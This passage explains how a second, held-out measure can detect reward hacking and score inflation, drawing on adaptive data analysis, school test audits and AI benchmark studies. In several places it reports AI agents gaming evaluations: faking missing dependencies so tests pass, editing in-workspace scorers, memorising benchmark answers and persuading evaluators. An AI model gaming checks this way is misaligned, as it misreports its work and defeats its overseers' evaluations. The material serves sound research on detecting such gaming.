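In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training rows and 10,000 held-out rows. Each row had 10,000 attributes filled with random numbers and a label set by coin flip, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. The analyst kept only attributes that had a correlation of at least 0.01 with the label, in the same direction, in both sets, and built a classifier by adding up 500 of them. The classifier scored over 63% on both the training rows and the held-out rows.

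Attributes that pass the filter by luck have an average correlation of about 0.0153 with the label in the held-out rows. One such attribute is useless, but the sum of 500 has a mean of $500 \times 0.0153 \approx 7.6$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{500} \approx 22.4$, so it has the correct sign about 63% of the time. Both scores are 13 points too high and the gap between them is zero, so $t$ is 1 although neither test has a loophole.

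Using the sibling score to choose when to stop training has a milder version of this effect. If random variation gives that score a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-scoring of 20 equally good checkpoints will score nearly 4 points above its true level on average, and the gap will be too small by the same amount.

Selection can also favour shared exploits directly. Suppose that of 100 training runs, 80 are clean, 15 use an exploit that leaves a gap between the two scores, and 5 use one that raises both. A developer who discards every run with a gap has 85 left. If the developer then keeps the run with the highest scores on both tests, that run will probably be one of the 5 that use the shared exploit.

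Repeated use does not always do so much damage. After years of competition on ImageNet, models still ranked in almost the same order on new images. Dwork and colleagues' analyst checked thousands of separate attributes against the held-out rows. A developer who runs a sibling measure a few dozen times is closer to the ImageNet case, though an automated search over training settings may not be.

To make reuse safe, Dwork and colleagues put an algorithm called Thresholdout between the analyst and the held-out data. It compares the training and held-out scores. If they are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that there is no sign of overfitting. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. It stops answering queries when the budget runs out. The number of safe queries can grow exponentially with the size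 of the held-out set, provided few of them reveal overfitting. In the coin-flip simulation, Thresholdout's reported accuracy stayed within about 4 percentage points of the true 50%.

They also analysed a stricter rule that answers only "pass" or "fail" and stops after a set number of failures. With 100 checks and at most three failures, there are about 167,000 possible sequences of answers, compared with $2^{100}$ without the limit. The chance of a misleading result on the last check is therefore at most 167,000 times the chance for a check planned in advance. With 1,000 held-out items, a planned check has a chance of under 1 in 200 million of being off by 10 points or more, so the chance for the last check is below 0.1%.

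These guarantees apply only to new items from the same source as the held-out ones. An exploit that works on every item from that source will also work on new ones, so its score is correct by this standard. Limiting queries stops developers from fitting the chance features of a sibling measure, but it doesn't prevent exploits that rely on a shared format, a shared judge or a leaky environment.

### Independent scoring and transcripts

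Another precaution is to score the sibling measure with something that played no part in training. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a large vision-language model to judge the trained models' answers, but only during evaluation, so the models had no chance to adapt to it. The judge may still have shared errors with the training reward, as the larger reward model did in the study by Eisenstein and colleagues. Its instructions also listed the kinds of hacking to look for, such as needless refusals and stock replies, so it was less likely to flag other kinds.

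Two independent scorers can also contradict each other. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families and found that the rank correlation between the judges' scores was 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, whether a model seems to have improved could depend on which judge the developer uses.

Human ratings avoid some of the errors that models share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared what models reported about themselves with ratings of their behaviour. Ratings by language-model judges agreed with the self-reports in a way that human ratings of the same samples did not. A researcher who had only the judges' ratings would have taken this agreement as evidence of convergent validity. The judges' ratings of wordiness also correlated at 0.87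 with response length, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. But people have biases too, and reward models learn from human preferences, so a preference for confident or well-formatted answers could affect both the training metric and the human check.

Reading the model's outputs can reveal an exploit even when $t$ is 1 and there is no gap. The answer key showed Rentschler and Roberts that accuracy had collapsed, and reading the outputs showed them how the model was persuading its evaluators. This is harder with agents, whose transcripts are so long that evaluators usually have a language model read them. *Incident-Arena* had four models judge the same 2,272 attempts for reward hacking. One judge, Astra, labelled many more attempts as suspicious or as exploits than the others did, so how much hacking an audit reports depends partly on which model reads the transcripts.

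Reading a model's outputs does not always reveal that both scores are inflated. A model that has memorised the answers to both tests can write a plausible solution to each problem. A program that fails only on cases neither test suite covers looks like an honest attempt, and it may well be one.

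## What audits of high-stakes school tests found

American states and school districts have long rewarded or penalised schools according to their pupils' test scores, and since around 1990 education researchers have checked those scores against a second measure. The high-stakes test corresponds to the training metric. The sibling measure is an audit test, which covers the same subject but has little or no effect on the school.

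Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, define score inflation as a rise in scores larger than pupils' better mastery of the subject would warrant. They regard it as a case of Campbell's law, the counterpart of Goodhart's law for social statistics. (This is the same Campbell who devised the multitrait-multimethod matrix with Fiske.)

An audit usually compares gains over the same years. Because the two tests have different scales, researchers divide each gain by the standard deviation $s$ of pupils' scores, which gives an effect size:

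$$d = \frac{\bar x_{\text{later}} - \bar x_{\text{earlier}}}{s}$$

If the effect size is 0.4 on the high-stakes test and 0.1 on the audit test, the difference to explain is 0.3. That would be a large difference, since teaching third graders in small classes in Tennessee raised their reading scores by an effect size of about 0.25.

Koretz and Béguin describe two ways teachers can inflate scores without cheating. One is reallocation, moving lesson time to whatever the test covers. Suppose a mathematics course has five equally important topics and the test covers three of them. Teachers concentrate on those three, and pupils gain 10 points on each but lose 5 on each of the other two. The test score rises by 10 points, while mastery of the course rises by only $(3 \times 10 - 2 \times 5)/5 = 4$. The other 6 points are inflation, even though pupils did improve at everything on the test.

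Coaching exploits details of the test that don't matter outside it. Questions on Pythagoras's theorem usually have whole-number answers, so a guide to the tenth-grade test in Massachusetts advised pupils to memorise the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil who does this can answer the questions without understanding the theorem.

### A district that changed its test

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) studied third graders in a large, poor urban district. Until 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice test that the researchers call Test C, and then it switched to a similar one, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again to 840 pupils in 36 schools.

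The district reported scores as grade equivalents, in school years and months. A score of 3.7 was the national average for third graders in spring. The table gives the mathematics score of the median school:

| Year | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, the district's own test | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, newly introduced | 3.7 |
| 1990 | Test B, in its fourth year | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Test C, given by the researchers | 3.8 |

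Mathematics scores fell by about half a school year when the district switched to a new test, then recovered. On the old test, pupils in 1990 were four months behind those of 1986, although the district's own results suggested that the two groups were equally good at mathematics.

Part of the drop in 1987 came from harder national norms, because the publisher had set the norms for Test B seven years after those for Test C. After Koretz and colleagues converted the 1990 results on Test C to newer norms, the median school scored 3.7, six months lower than on Test B. Among the roughly 750 pupils who took both tests that year, the median mathematics score was at the 67th percentile nationally on Test B and the 51st on Test C.

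The differences were smaller in vocabulary (48th against 35th) and in reading (42nd against 38th). Reading scores on Test B had risen by only one month since 1987, so there was little recent gain that could have been inflated. But reading scores on Test C had fallen by four months since 1986, which suggests that some of the old scores had also depended on familiarity with the test.

Changes in the district's population cannot account for the overall decline in scores on Test C, because average minority enrolment hardly changed. Scores did tend to fall further in schools where minority enrolment grew, with correlations between −0.24 and −0.31. The researchers had also expected more score inflation in schools with more poor and minority pupils, but found almost no relation.

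### The "Texas miracle"

In the 1990s, Texas reported such large gains on its state test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), that people called them a miracle. Pupils had to pass the test to graduate from high school, and the results affected how teachers and principals were evaluated. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of pupils across the country and has no consequences for them or their teachers.

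Between 1994 and 1998, fourth graders' reading scores on NAEP rose by 0.13 standard deviations for white pupils in Texas and 0.15 for pupils of colour. On the state test, the gains of different groups ranged from 0.31 to 0.49. NAEP scores were also rising in the rest of the country, and only in fourth-grade mathematics did Texas clearly improve more than the nation. There the NAEP gains were between 0.25 and 0.43, but the gains on the state test were much larger still. (The mathematics comparison is less exact, because the NAEP figures cover 1992 to 1996 and the state figures 1994 to 1998.)

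The tests also gave different results on racial inequality. Officials credited the state's programme with narrowing the score gap between white and minority pupils. On NAEP, the average white fourth grader in 1998 scored one standard deviation above the average black fourth grader in reading, a slightly larger gap than in 1994. On the state test, the gap was about half as large and shrinking.

A ceiling on the state test could have produced some of this narrowing. If the best pupils already answer nearly everything correctly, only the others can improve much. In a sample of 20 Texas schools, 7% of pupils answered at least 95% of the state's reading questions correctly. However, a ceiling would also hold down the average gain, and so would make the size of the Texas gains harder to explain.

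### How common is the discrepancy?

Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different testing systems, not only in Texas. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) report that scores in four states in the 1990s rose over two years by an average of 0.08 standard deviations more on the state tests than on NAEP. An earlier study by Ho found the same average across 26 states between 2003 and 2005.

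For their own estimate, reardon and colleagues used 628 pairs of two-year score changes between 2009 and 2024. Each pair compared the change on the state test with the change on NAEP for the same state, grade and subject. They excluded the pandemic years and any period in which a state changed its test or pass marks. On average, state scores rose by 0.045 standard deviations more than NAEP scores. The excess varied, and was about zero between 2011 and 2013.

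A difference of this size is detectable in an average over many states but usually not in a single state's results. NAEP typically tests about 1,750 pupils per state in each grade and subject, so the estimated two-year change for a state has a typical error of about 0.044, nearly as large as the average excess. The discrepancy in Texas reading was at least 0.16 over four years, which is much harder to attribute to sampling error.

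### Different content

A state test and NAEP may disagree because they cover different things. Klein and colleagues did not compare the two tests' content in detail, and they quote the measurement researcher Robert Linn's warning that "divergence of trends does not prove that NAEP is right". But they doubt that reading and mathematics could mean something so different in Texas than they do elsewhere.

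Jacob used results on individual test items from Texas to examine whether differences between the state test and NAEP explained why their trends diverged. Some obvious differences, such as NAEP's written-answer questions and its use of calculators and rulers, did not explain it. Differences in skills and format did explain why fourth graders improved faster on the state test, but not why eighth graders did.

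Even the fourth graders' gains were not necessarily sound, because that depends on what people take the score to mean. If Texas taught a skill that NAEP doesn't test, pupils may have really learned it, but it would be a mistake to call the gain an improvement in mathematics as a whole. If pupils only got better at a certain type of question, few parents or employers would count that as mathematics.

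In 2001 a panel convened by NAEP's governing board advised that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, because differences in format and difficulty could limit how well the trends agreed. Koretz and Béguin object that this confuses the design of a test with what it is supposed to measure. Tests are rarely meant to measure how well students handle a particular format, so a gain that disappears when the format changes is usually a reason to distrust the score.

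The study of the anonymous district included a more direct check, an alternate test that matched the content of Test B but used other formats, such as open-ended questions and multiple-choice questions with more than one correct answer. The researchers expected these formats to be harder for everyone, so they first gave both tests in two districts that did not use Test B as their high-stakes test to learn which scores corresponded. After adjusting for the difference in difficulty, they found that pupils in the anonymous district scored 15 percentile points lower on the alternate test than on Test B in mathematics, and 7 points lower in reading. A mismatch in content can hardly explain those differences.

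### Less effort on a test that does not count

Pupils may not try as hard on an audit test as on a high-stakes one. Klein and colleagues answer that low effort would reduce NAEP scores by a similar amount every year and so would not affect the gains. This assumes that effort stayed constant, and Koretz and Béguin think motivation could bias even a comparison of trends. But Texas fourth graders improved substantially on NAEP mathematics, so a test without consequences can show large gains.

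Koretz and colleagues checked for weak motivation in 1991 by giving about 136 pupils a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind, a few weeks after the district's own testing. The result had no consequences for the pupils, yet their median score in mathematics was at the 78th percentile both times. The median fell from the 57th to the 55th percentile in reading and rose from the 61st to the 63rd in vocabulary.

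The pupils had just taken a nearly identical test, so practice might have hidden some loss of effort. But for reduced effort to explain the shortfall of 16 percentile points on Test C, practice would have had to offset a large drop in effort almost exactly.

The same result shows that pupils had learned more than particular questions, since what they learned about Test B worked equally well on new questions of the same kind. An audit that used the parallel form would have found no inflation, because coaching for Test B was a shared exploit that raised both scores.

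### Correlated scores and inflated averages

Klein and colleagues also gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. Pupils who did well on one tended to do well on the others. State mathematics scores correlated at 0.46 with an open-ended mathematics test from the Stanford 9 series, and at 0.48 with each of two science tests. A defender of the state test could cite these correlations as evidence that it measured what it should.

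The evidence looks different for whole schools. Averaging over many pupils removes much of the noise, so correlations between school averages are normally higher than those between pupils' scores. This happened with the tests that the researchers gave:

| Pair of tests | Correlation across pupils | Correlation across schools |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford science and Stanford mathematics | 0.55 | 0.78 |
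| State mathematics and Stanford mathematics | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| State mathematics and state reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Pupils' scores on the state and Stanford mathematics tests were correlated, but schools' average scores on the two tests were almost uncorrelated. Both can be true because school averages varied much less than pupils' scores. On the state test, the published standard deviations were 13.62 for pupils and 3.80 for school averages, so differences between schools made up only about $3.80^2/13.62^2 \approx 8\%$ of the variance. The proportion for the Stanford test was nearly the same. Most of the correlation across pupils therefore comes from differences between pupils at the same school.

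If the schools' averages had correlated at 0.78 instead of 0.02, the correlation across pupils would have increased by only about $0.08 \times 0.76 \approx 0.06$, from 0.46 to 0.52. Coaching that lifts every pupil in some schools and none in others can make school averages meaningless while barely changing the correlation across pupils. Coaching that raises every pupil's score equally changes neither correlation.

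Klein and colleagues are reluctant to generalise from the 20 schools because they are a small sample from one part of the state. With so few schools, the measured correlation was 0.02 but the true one could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5. Another odd result was that schools with more poor pupils scored lower on the Stanford mathematics test, with a correlation of −0.72, but not on the state test, where the correlation was 0.13. The schools with the most and the fewest poor pupils both did better on the state test than those in between. One possible reason is that the poorest schools spent the most time preparing for it.

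State mathematics scores also correlated far more strongly with state reading scores (0.81 across pupils) than with scores on the other mathematics test (0.46). This is poor discriminant validity by Campbell and Fiske's standards. Coaching could explain it, but so could the multiple-choice format that the two state tests shared.

The average excess and the correlation are also separate in the recent national data. Reardon and colleagues estimate that, across states, true changes on the state test and on NAEP correlated at 0.61 in the years since 2015. The correlation could be as high as 0.87 if state scores contain as much unmeasured error as the researchers consider plausible. The average excess of the state tests was about 0.05 standard deviations under either assumption. Although state results are too high on average, they can improve an estimate of a state's change on NAEP. Combining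 the two sources and correcting for the excess cut the typical error from 0.046 to 0.022.

### Phelps's dispute of the early evidence

The debate over score inflation began in 1988, when John Cannell reported that almost every state and most districts claimed to score above the national average, a pattern known as the "Lake Wobegon effect". Researchers at a federally funded testing centre attributed this to teaching to the test. In *Source of Lake Wobegon*, Phelps objects that they had little evidence for this explanation and had dismissed a rival one, deliberate cheating by educators. One of their main sources was the 1991 experiment, which used unidentified tests in an unidentified district.

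The study's anonymity is a weakness because outsiders can't compare the content of Tests B and C or repeat the work. Koretz and colleagues had promised confidentiality because districts saw taking part as politically risky, and one district withdrew a few weeks before the testing. The published results were also preliminary and covered one grade in one district. The later audits avoid the anonymity problem because they name the states and use published scores.

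Cheating is harder to rule out. Texas had documented cases, and a teacher who corrects answer sheets raises the high-stakes score without affecting NAEP, which creates the same discrepancy as coaching. In the anonymous district, altered answer sheets or leaked questions would have raised scores on the district's own test but not on the parallel form. The scores matched, so cheating is an unlikely explanation for the few classrooms sampled there. Phelps disputes the cause of the inflated scores, but a school board that relied on them would be misled whatever the cause.

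### Audit questions inside the test

Separate audit tests have practical limits. NAEP covers only a few grades, is not given every year, and provides no results for individual schools. Koretz and Béguin therefore propose self-monitoring assessments, in which the high-stakes test itself contains some audit questions. These measure the same subject but avoid the patterns that teachers can predict. Pupils answer them under the same conditions as the rest of the test, so their motivation should not differ between the two sets of questions.

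An audit question can cover a part of the curriculum that the test usually omits (a content audit question) or familiar content in an unfamiliar way (a style audit question). For example, if every ordinary question on Pythagoras's theorem has a whole-number answer, a style audit question could allow a calculator and have an answer that isn't a whole number. Pupils who only memorised the usual ratios would get it wrong.

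Koretz and Béguin describe five designs, which differ mainly in when the audit questions enter the test:

| Design | Audit questions | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | The same ones from the first year on | All questions share one scale from the start | Designers must guess what teachers will coach, and teachers may come to know the audit questions |
| Rotating | Several sets, tried out in the first year and then alternated | Harder to prepare for | Designers must still guess in advance |
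| Added later | Introduced after two or more years | Designers can target patterns that teachers already exploit | No reliable common scale with the earlier tests |
| Combined | Some from the first year, more added later | The early questions connect the later ones to the original scale | Takes up more of the test, and fails if teachers coach the early questions |
| External link | Added at any time, and also given to pupils elsewhere | A common scale even for late additions | Expensive, and pupils elsewhere may follow another curriculum or make less effort |

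The problem of scale arises because test publishers repeat some questions from year to year to keep scores comparable. Suppose that 60% of pupils answer these linking questions correctly in the first year and 70% in the third, entirely because of coaching. The standard procedure treats the increase as a real improvement in mathematics. If 50% then answer some new audit questions correctly, the procedure overestimates those pupils' ability and so rates the questions as harder than they are, which hides the score inflation.

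An evaluator can avoid this by comparing groups of pupils. Suppose that heavily coached pupils get 75% of the ordinary questions and 55% of the audit questions right, while other pupils get 80% and 66%. The drops of 20 and 14 points mean little by themselves, because the audit questions may just be harder. But if the audit questions are harder by the same amount for both groups, the coached pupils' extra 6-point drop is a sign of inflation. An earlier study in Kentucky used similar reasoning with new and reused questions. In three of four mathematics comparisons, the new questions were relatively harder for pupils in schools that had reported larger gains, but the reading comparisons showed no such pattern.

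A test with no predictable patterns would make audit questions unnecessary, but Koretz and Béguin think writing one would take too much work and would make it hard to compare scores between years. They also expect political resistance to audit questions, because officials, like teachers, want large gains, and audit questions can only lower the reported gains or leave them unchanged.

### Three trials in New York

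Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, ran the first trials of audit questions, using New York State's mathematics tests in three grades. They chose New York because score inflation was already well documented there, so they could see whether the questions would detect it. Over three years, eighth-grade scores on the state mathematics test had risen nearly seven times as much as the state's NAEP scores did over the four years spanning that period.

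To find suitable questions, the researchers compared New York's curriculum standards with broader ones, including NAEP's. They then went through several years of past tests, looking for topics that never appeared and for content that always appeared in the same form. The three studies had different weaknesses:

| Study | Audit questions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A | Six, in a separate trial test that did not count | Small samples of pupils, who may not have tried hard |
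| B | At most four in each version of the real test | Too few questions per pupil |
| C | The state's own new questions on standards it had not tested before | The researchers could not choose the questions |

The audit questions might have been harder, so the researchers checked whether the difference in performance between ordinary and audit questions was larger for pupils who were likely to have received more test preparation. They were most interested in "bubble" pupils, who had scored just below the pass mark for proficiency the year before. Schools have a direct incentive to concentrate on these pupils, because a small improvement is enough for them to pass. The researchers also looked at poverty, since earlier work had found more drilling for tests in poor schools. Poverty is a less specific sign of test preparation, because pupils in poor schools might struggle with unfamiliar questions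 for other reasons.

In many of the trials, the difference was larger for bubble pupils and in poorer schools, as Koretz and colleagues had predicted, but in a number of others they found no such relation. The designs were biased against finding one, mainly because they included few audit questions and, in Study A, few pupils. The trials that found no relation are therefore weak evidence against the method. Inflation in New York was severe, so a state that found no difference on four audit questions could not conclude that its scores were sound.

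## How to choose the second measure

A second measure that closely resembles the training metric shares more of its exploits. A less similar measure shares fewer, but there are more reasons other than reward hacking for its scores to differ. In the school audits, the parallel form of Test B was so similar to the original that coaching raised both scores and no gap appeared. NAEP was different enough to reveal large gaps, but people could argue that it tested other content.

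Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, measured this trade-off for 20 ways of rewriting benchmark questions, from swapping in synonyms to writing new questions based on the old ones. They fine-tuned ten clean models on five benchmarks and scored each method on fidelity and resistance. Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the rewriting. Resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which a model's result stays the same after it is trained on the originals.

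An unchanged benchmark has perfect fidelity but may have poor resistance. Replacing a mathematics test with a history test would give good resistance but poor fidelity. None of the 20 methods did well on both properties, and none was significantly more resistant than the unchanged version on all five benchmarks.

Their fidelity standard is stricter than a comparison of total scores requires. If a model gets just the first two of five questions right on one version and just the last two on the other, it scores 40% both times, but fidelity is 20%. Detecting a gap requires only that clean models' totals on one test predict their totals on the other. New questions can meet that standard without matching the old ones individually, as ConStat's did.

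The table lists the main options, roughly from nearest to most distant.

| Sibling measure | Catches | Misses | Usual cause of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests of the same work | Stored answers, code that fits only the known tests | Memorised or copied solutions, faults that neither set of tests covers | Harder hidden tests, honest mistakes |
| Same task with a shortcut closed | Use of that shortcut | Every other exploit | Loss of legitimate help, such as documentation |
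| Same questions, reworded | Memorised wording | Memorised answers that carry over to the new wording | Rewording that changes the difficulty |
| New tasks of the same kind | Leaked items, published solutions | Tricks that suit the format, grader or environment | New tasks that are harder |
| Another benchmark for the same capability | Tuning to one benchmark's style | Exploits of a shared format or judge | Different content or answer format |
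| Human review of the same work | Work that passes the tests without doing the job | Memorised solutions, faults that reviewers overlook | Strict reviewers, matters of taste |
| Results in real use | Most exploits that depend on test conditions | Failures that nobody notices or records | Different users, tasks and circumstances |

### A procedure

A developer can choose the second measure in six steps. The example here is a coding agent that the developer trains on bug fixes and scores with automatic tests.

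1. **State the construct.** Bean and colleagues advise benchmark designers to say what the construct covers, what it excludes and which parts need separate measurement. "Fixes the reported bug" and "writes a fix that the project would accept" are different constructs. Untidy code is a failure only under the second.

2. **List the likely exploits.** The developer can go through everything the agent can remember, read or change. It may remember the published fix, find it in the version history, write code that satisfies only the tests, or alter the tests. Early transcripts will add less obvious entries. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), agents that had to set up software sometimes wrote a stand-in for a missing component, and the tests then passed. Telling them not to do this reduced the problem but didn't prevent it.

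3. **Pick a measure on which those exploits should fail.** In terms of the carry-over formula, $t$ should be close to zero for the exploits that matter most. If several measures qualify, the nearest is usually best, because it leaves the fewest innocent explanations for a gap.

4. **Check reference models.** Both tests should rank these models similarly and spread them out, and some of the models should score close to the one under examination. The developer also needs to record how far honest models lie from the fitted curve, because the next step depends on it.

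5. **Set the number of items and the alarm threshold in advance.** The earlier formula for the smallest detectable gap can be turned around. If models score about 80% on two tests with comparable scales, and honest models scatter around the curve with standard deviation $\tau$, then reliably detecting a gap $G$ takes

$$n \approx \frac{0.32}{(G/2.8)^2 - \tau^2}$$

 items per test, with $G$ and $\tau$ as fractions. For a gap of 5 points, this is about 1,000 items if honest models lie exactly on the curve, 1,460 if they scatter by 1 point and 3,400 if they scatter by 1.5. Above about 1.8 points, no number of items is enough, and the developer needs a different sibling measure. In the feasible cases the alarm should go off at a gap of 3.5 points, which is 1.96 standard errors.

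6. **Restrict access.** The agent must not be able to reach the sibling measure, and the people who tune the agent should see its results as rarely as possible.

Keeping the second measure out of an agent's reach takes some engineering. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), each task has one scorer in the agent's workspace, which the agent can read and sometimes edit. A separate evaluator in an isolated container recomputes the metric on data the agent cannot reach. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for office-style work, describes adding the grading files only after the agent's process is sealed off, then checking whether the agent retrieved benchmark material from the web. The web check is necessary because hiding the local files does not help if the answers are public.

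Writing new tasks avoids the problem of public answers. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) has 100 coding tasks written by experts, 76 of them private. Its developers compared the tasks with 93 public datasets to check that they were not too similar to existing ones.

### Building an equivalent test set

New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones. ConStat corrects for this difference with reference models. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) instead tried to avoid it by writing a "retro-holdout", a test set that could pass for a withheld part of the public benchmark. If the two sets are equivalent, a model never exposed to the public set should score the same on both, apart from chance.

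Haimes and colleagues targeted TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Its creators had filtered many of the questions by discarding those that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly. That version is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the filtering. Haimes and colleagues therefore copied only unfiltered questions from the Misconceptions category.

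For each new entry, they drew an old one at random and wrote another on a similar topic with similar syntax. They also matched less obvious patterns, such as the number of answer options, the many questions that begin with "What happens if", and the frequency of mistakes. They used no language models for the writing, in case this made the questions easier for some models than for others. Then they revised the set until it passed four checks:

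| Check | Method | Result | Expected if equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Three models from before TruthfulQA's release take both tests | Scores differ by 1.2 to 3.3 points | 0 |
| Classifier | A small language model learns to tell old entries from new | 53.7% correct | 50% |
| Human judgement | People pick the new entry out of a group of three | 31.3% correct | 33.3% |
| Similarity of meaning | The average similarity of entries within each set, compared with random divisions of all entries | p-value of 6.7% | Above 5% |

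The researchers then ran 20 models on both sets. Some scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. An earlier study had asked these three models to fill in a missing wrong answer from TruthfulQA, and they reproduced the exact words in 10%, 12% and 15% of cases, respectively. Mistral 7B had memorized the most by this test but had the smallest gap, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

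Passing the four checks is limited evidence, because a check counts as passed when it finds no difference, and a small or noisy test is more likely to miss a real one. For two of the three older models, the margin of error on the difference in difficulty was 7 to 8 points, nearly as large as Mistral's gap.

The older models were also weak, and Haimes and colleagues explain that a weak model can score the same on two tests even when a strong model would find one harder. A primary school pupil, for example, might do equally well on a test of all school mathematics and on one that mixes primary and university mathematics, because the pupil can't do the hard questions on either. The researchers gave the older models examples and extra attempts to reduce this problem, but some of the 11 points for GPT-4 could still come from harder questions.

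The same checks are useful for existing comparisons. When Haimes and colleagues applied them to the 50 published questions of GSM1k, the classifier distinguished them from GSM8K questions slightly but significantly better than chance, and the similarity check also failed. This weakens the assumption that the two sets are interchangeable, though it does not show that GSM1k is harder.

A retro-holdout also stops being reliable once models can train on it. Parts of the TruthfulQA retro-holdout appeared on the web in January 2024, so it is only reliable for models whose training data ends before then. Because a retro-holdout closely copies the original's style, a model that developers have tuned to TruthfulQA's style would score higher on both sets.

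For new benchmarks, Haimes and colleagues suggest an easier method: withholding some of the questions from the start. A random split makes the two parts equivalent apart from chance, so the benchmark's developers don't need a classifier or a survey. They can then regularly compare scores on the public and private parts, and retire the benchmark once a significant gap appears.

### Does secrecy keep a test useful?

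Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied what makes benchmarks saturate, meaning that they can no longer distinguish the best models from each other. For each of 60 benchmarks, they took the highest score $s_1$ and the fifth-highest $s_5$ and calculated

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}$$

where $SE$ is the standard error of the difference. The index is close to 1 when the top five scores are within the noise. It was 0.7 or higher for 29 of the benchmarks, which the researchers count as high saturation. Expert-written benchmarks saturated less than others of comparable age. Keeping the test data private made no detectable difference, and the researchers advise benchmark creators not to rely on it alone.

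The finding on privacy is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so even a considerable benefit could have gone unnoticed. The finding on experts is somewhat stronger, but crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and older benchmarks tend to be more saturated, so it is hard to say how much the experts contributed.

Saturation is also different from reward hacking. Models can reach the top of a test by mastering the task, and a test may still separate the leaders because some of them have seen the answers. The index exaggerates saturation on large benchmarks because Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of items with its square root to keep a few huge test sets from dominating the results. At scores around 80%, a benchmark with 1,000 items and a 5-point spread between first and fifth place gets an index of 0.78, although that spread is 2.8 ordinary standard errors.

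A sibling measure is still worth keeping private because privacy prevents models from memorising its items, although the study did not test this separately. Developers can learn the general style of even a private test, though, and tune models to it. Expert authors can help prevent this by varying the tasks in ways that are hard to predict.

### Separate tests for incentives and measurement

Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, argues that school tests are predictable because of good measurement practice. To keep scores comparable, a testing agency reuses questions and gives its writers detailed guidelines, so that questions work similarly from year to year. This does no harm when a test has no consequences, but if teachers' careers depend on the results, teachers can use the same features to work out what to drill.

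Neal's example is the American accountancy exam. Between 2005 and 2010, the pass rate on its regulation section rose from just over 40% to over 50%. In 2011 the examiners changed the computer format but not the content, and the rate fell by more than a tenth. It partly recovered in 2012. Neal attributes this pattern to companies selling preparation courses, which had worked out the old format and then had to learn the new one. The mix of candidates may also have changed. The examiners had announced changes to the whole exam more than a year earlier, so well-prepared candidates could have hurried to sit the old version.

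Neal proposes two separate systems. One tracks what pupils know, using a conventional test with a stable scale and no consequences for teachers. The other is for setting rewards, and its test repeats no questions and keeps changing formats. Its scores therefore cannot be compared across years, but they only have to rank pupils who start from a similar level. With Koretz and Béguin's audit questions, by contrast, one test serves both purposes.

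A model developer can adopt the same division. Choosing between two answers, or two versions of a model, requires only a ranking, so training tasks can vary widely in format and don't need a common scale. The sibling measure should stay the same, and the developer should not use it for any decisions about the model's training. This is difficult to maintain in a company because managers want to use a stable, trusted score for decisions and publicity. Neal's argument implies that they need a different test for those purposes.

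### When the second measure is faulty

A gap can also come from a bad test. SWE-bench Verified has 500 bug-fixing tasks from open-source projects, and three software engineers checked each task before the benchmark's release in 2024. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a higher share.

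OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for details that a correct solution need not have. One task from the code checker pylint required a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests covered functions that the description left out, for instance because the original fix addressed three bugs and the description covered only one.

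About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed even if the other 362 tasks are all sound. A model that solved every sound task and none of the flawed ones would therefore score at most about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

Remembering the answer can help a model pass these tasks when skill isn't enough. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. All three models that OpenAI probed, from three companies, could reproduce original fixes or exact details of some tasks. Overly strict tests thus lower the scores of models that haven't seen the answers, while models that have seen them can still earn those points.

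Tests can be too lenient as well. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original fix changed, so a solution that breaks something else can pass. An audit of failed tasks, like OpenAI's, is good at finding tests that are too strict, but an evaluator has to examine solutions that passed to find the lenient ones.

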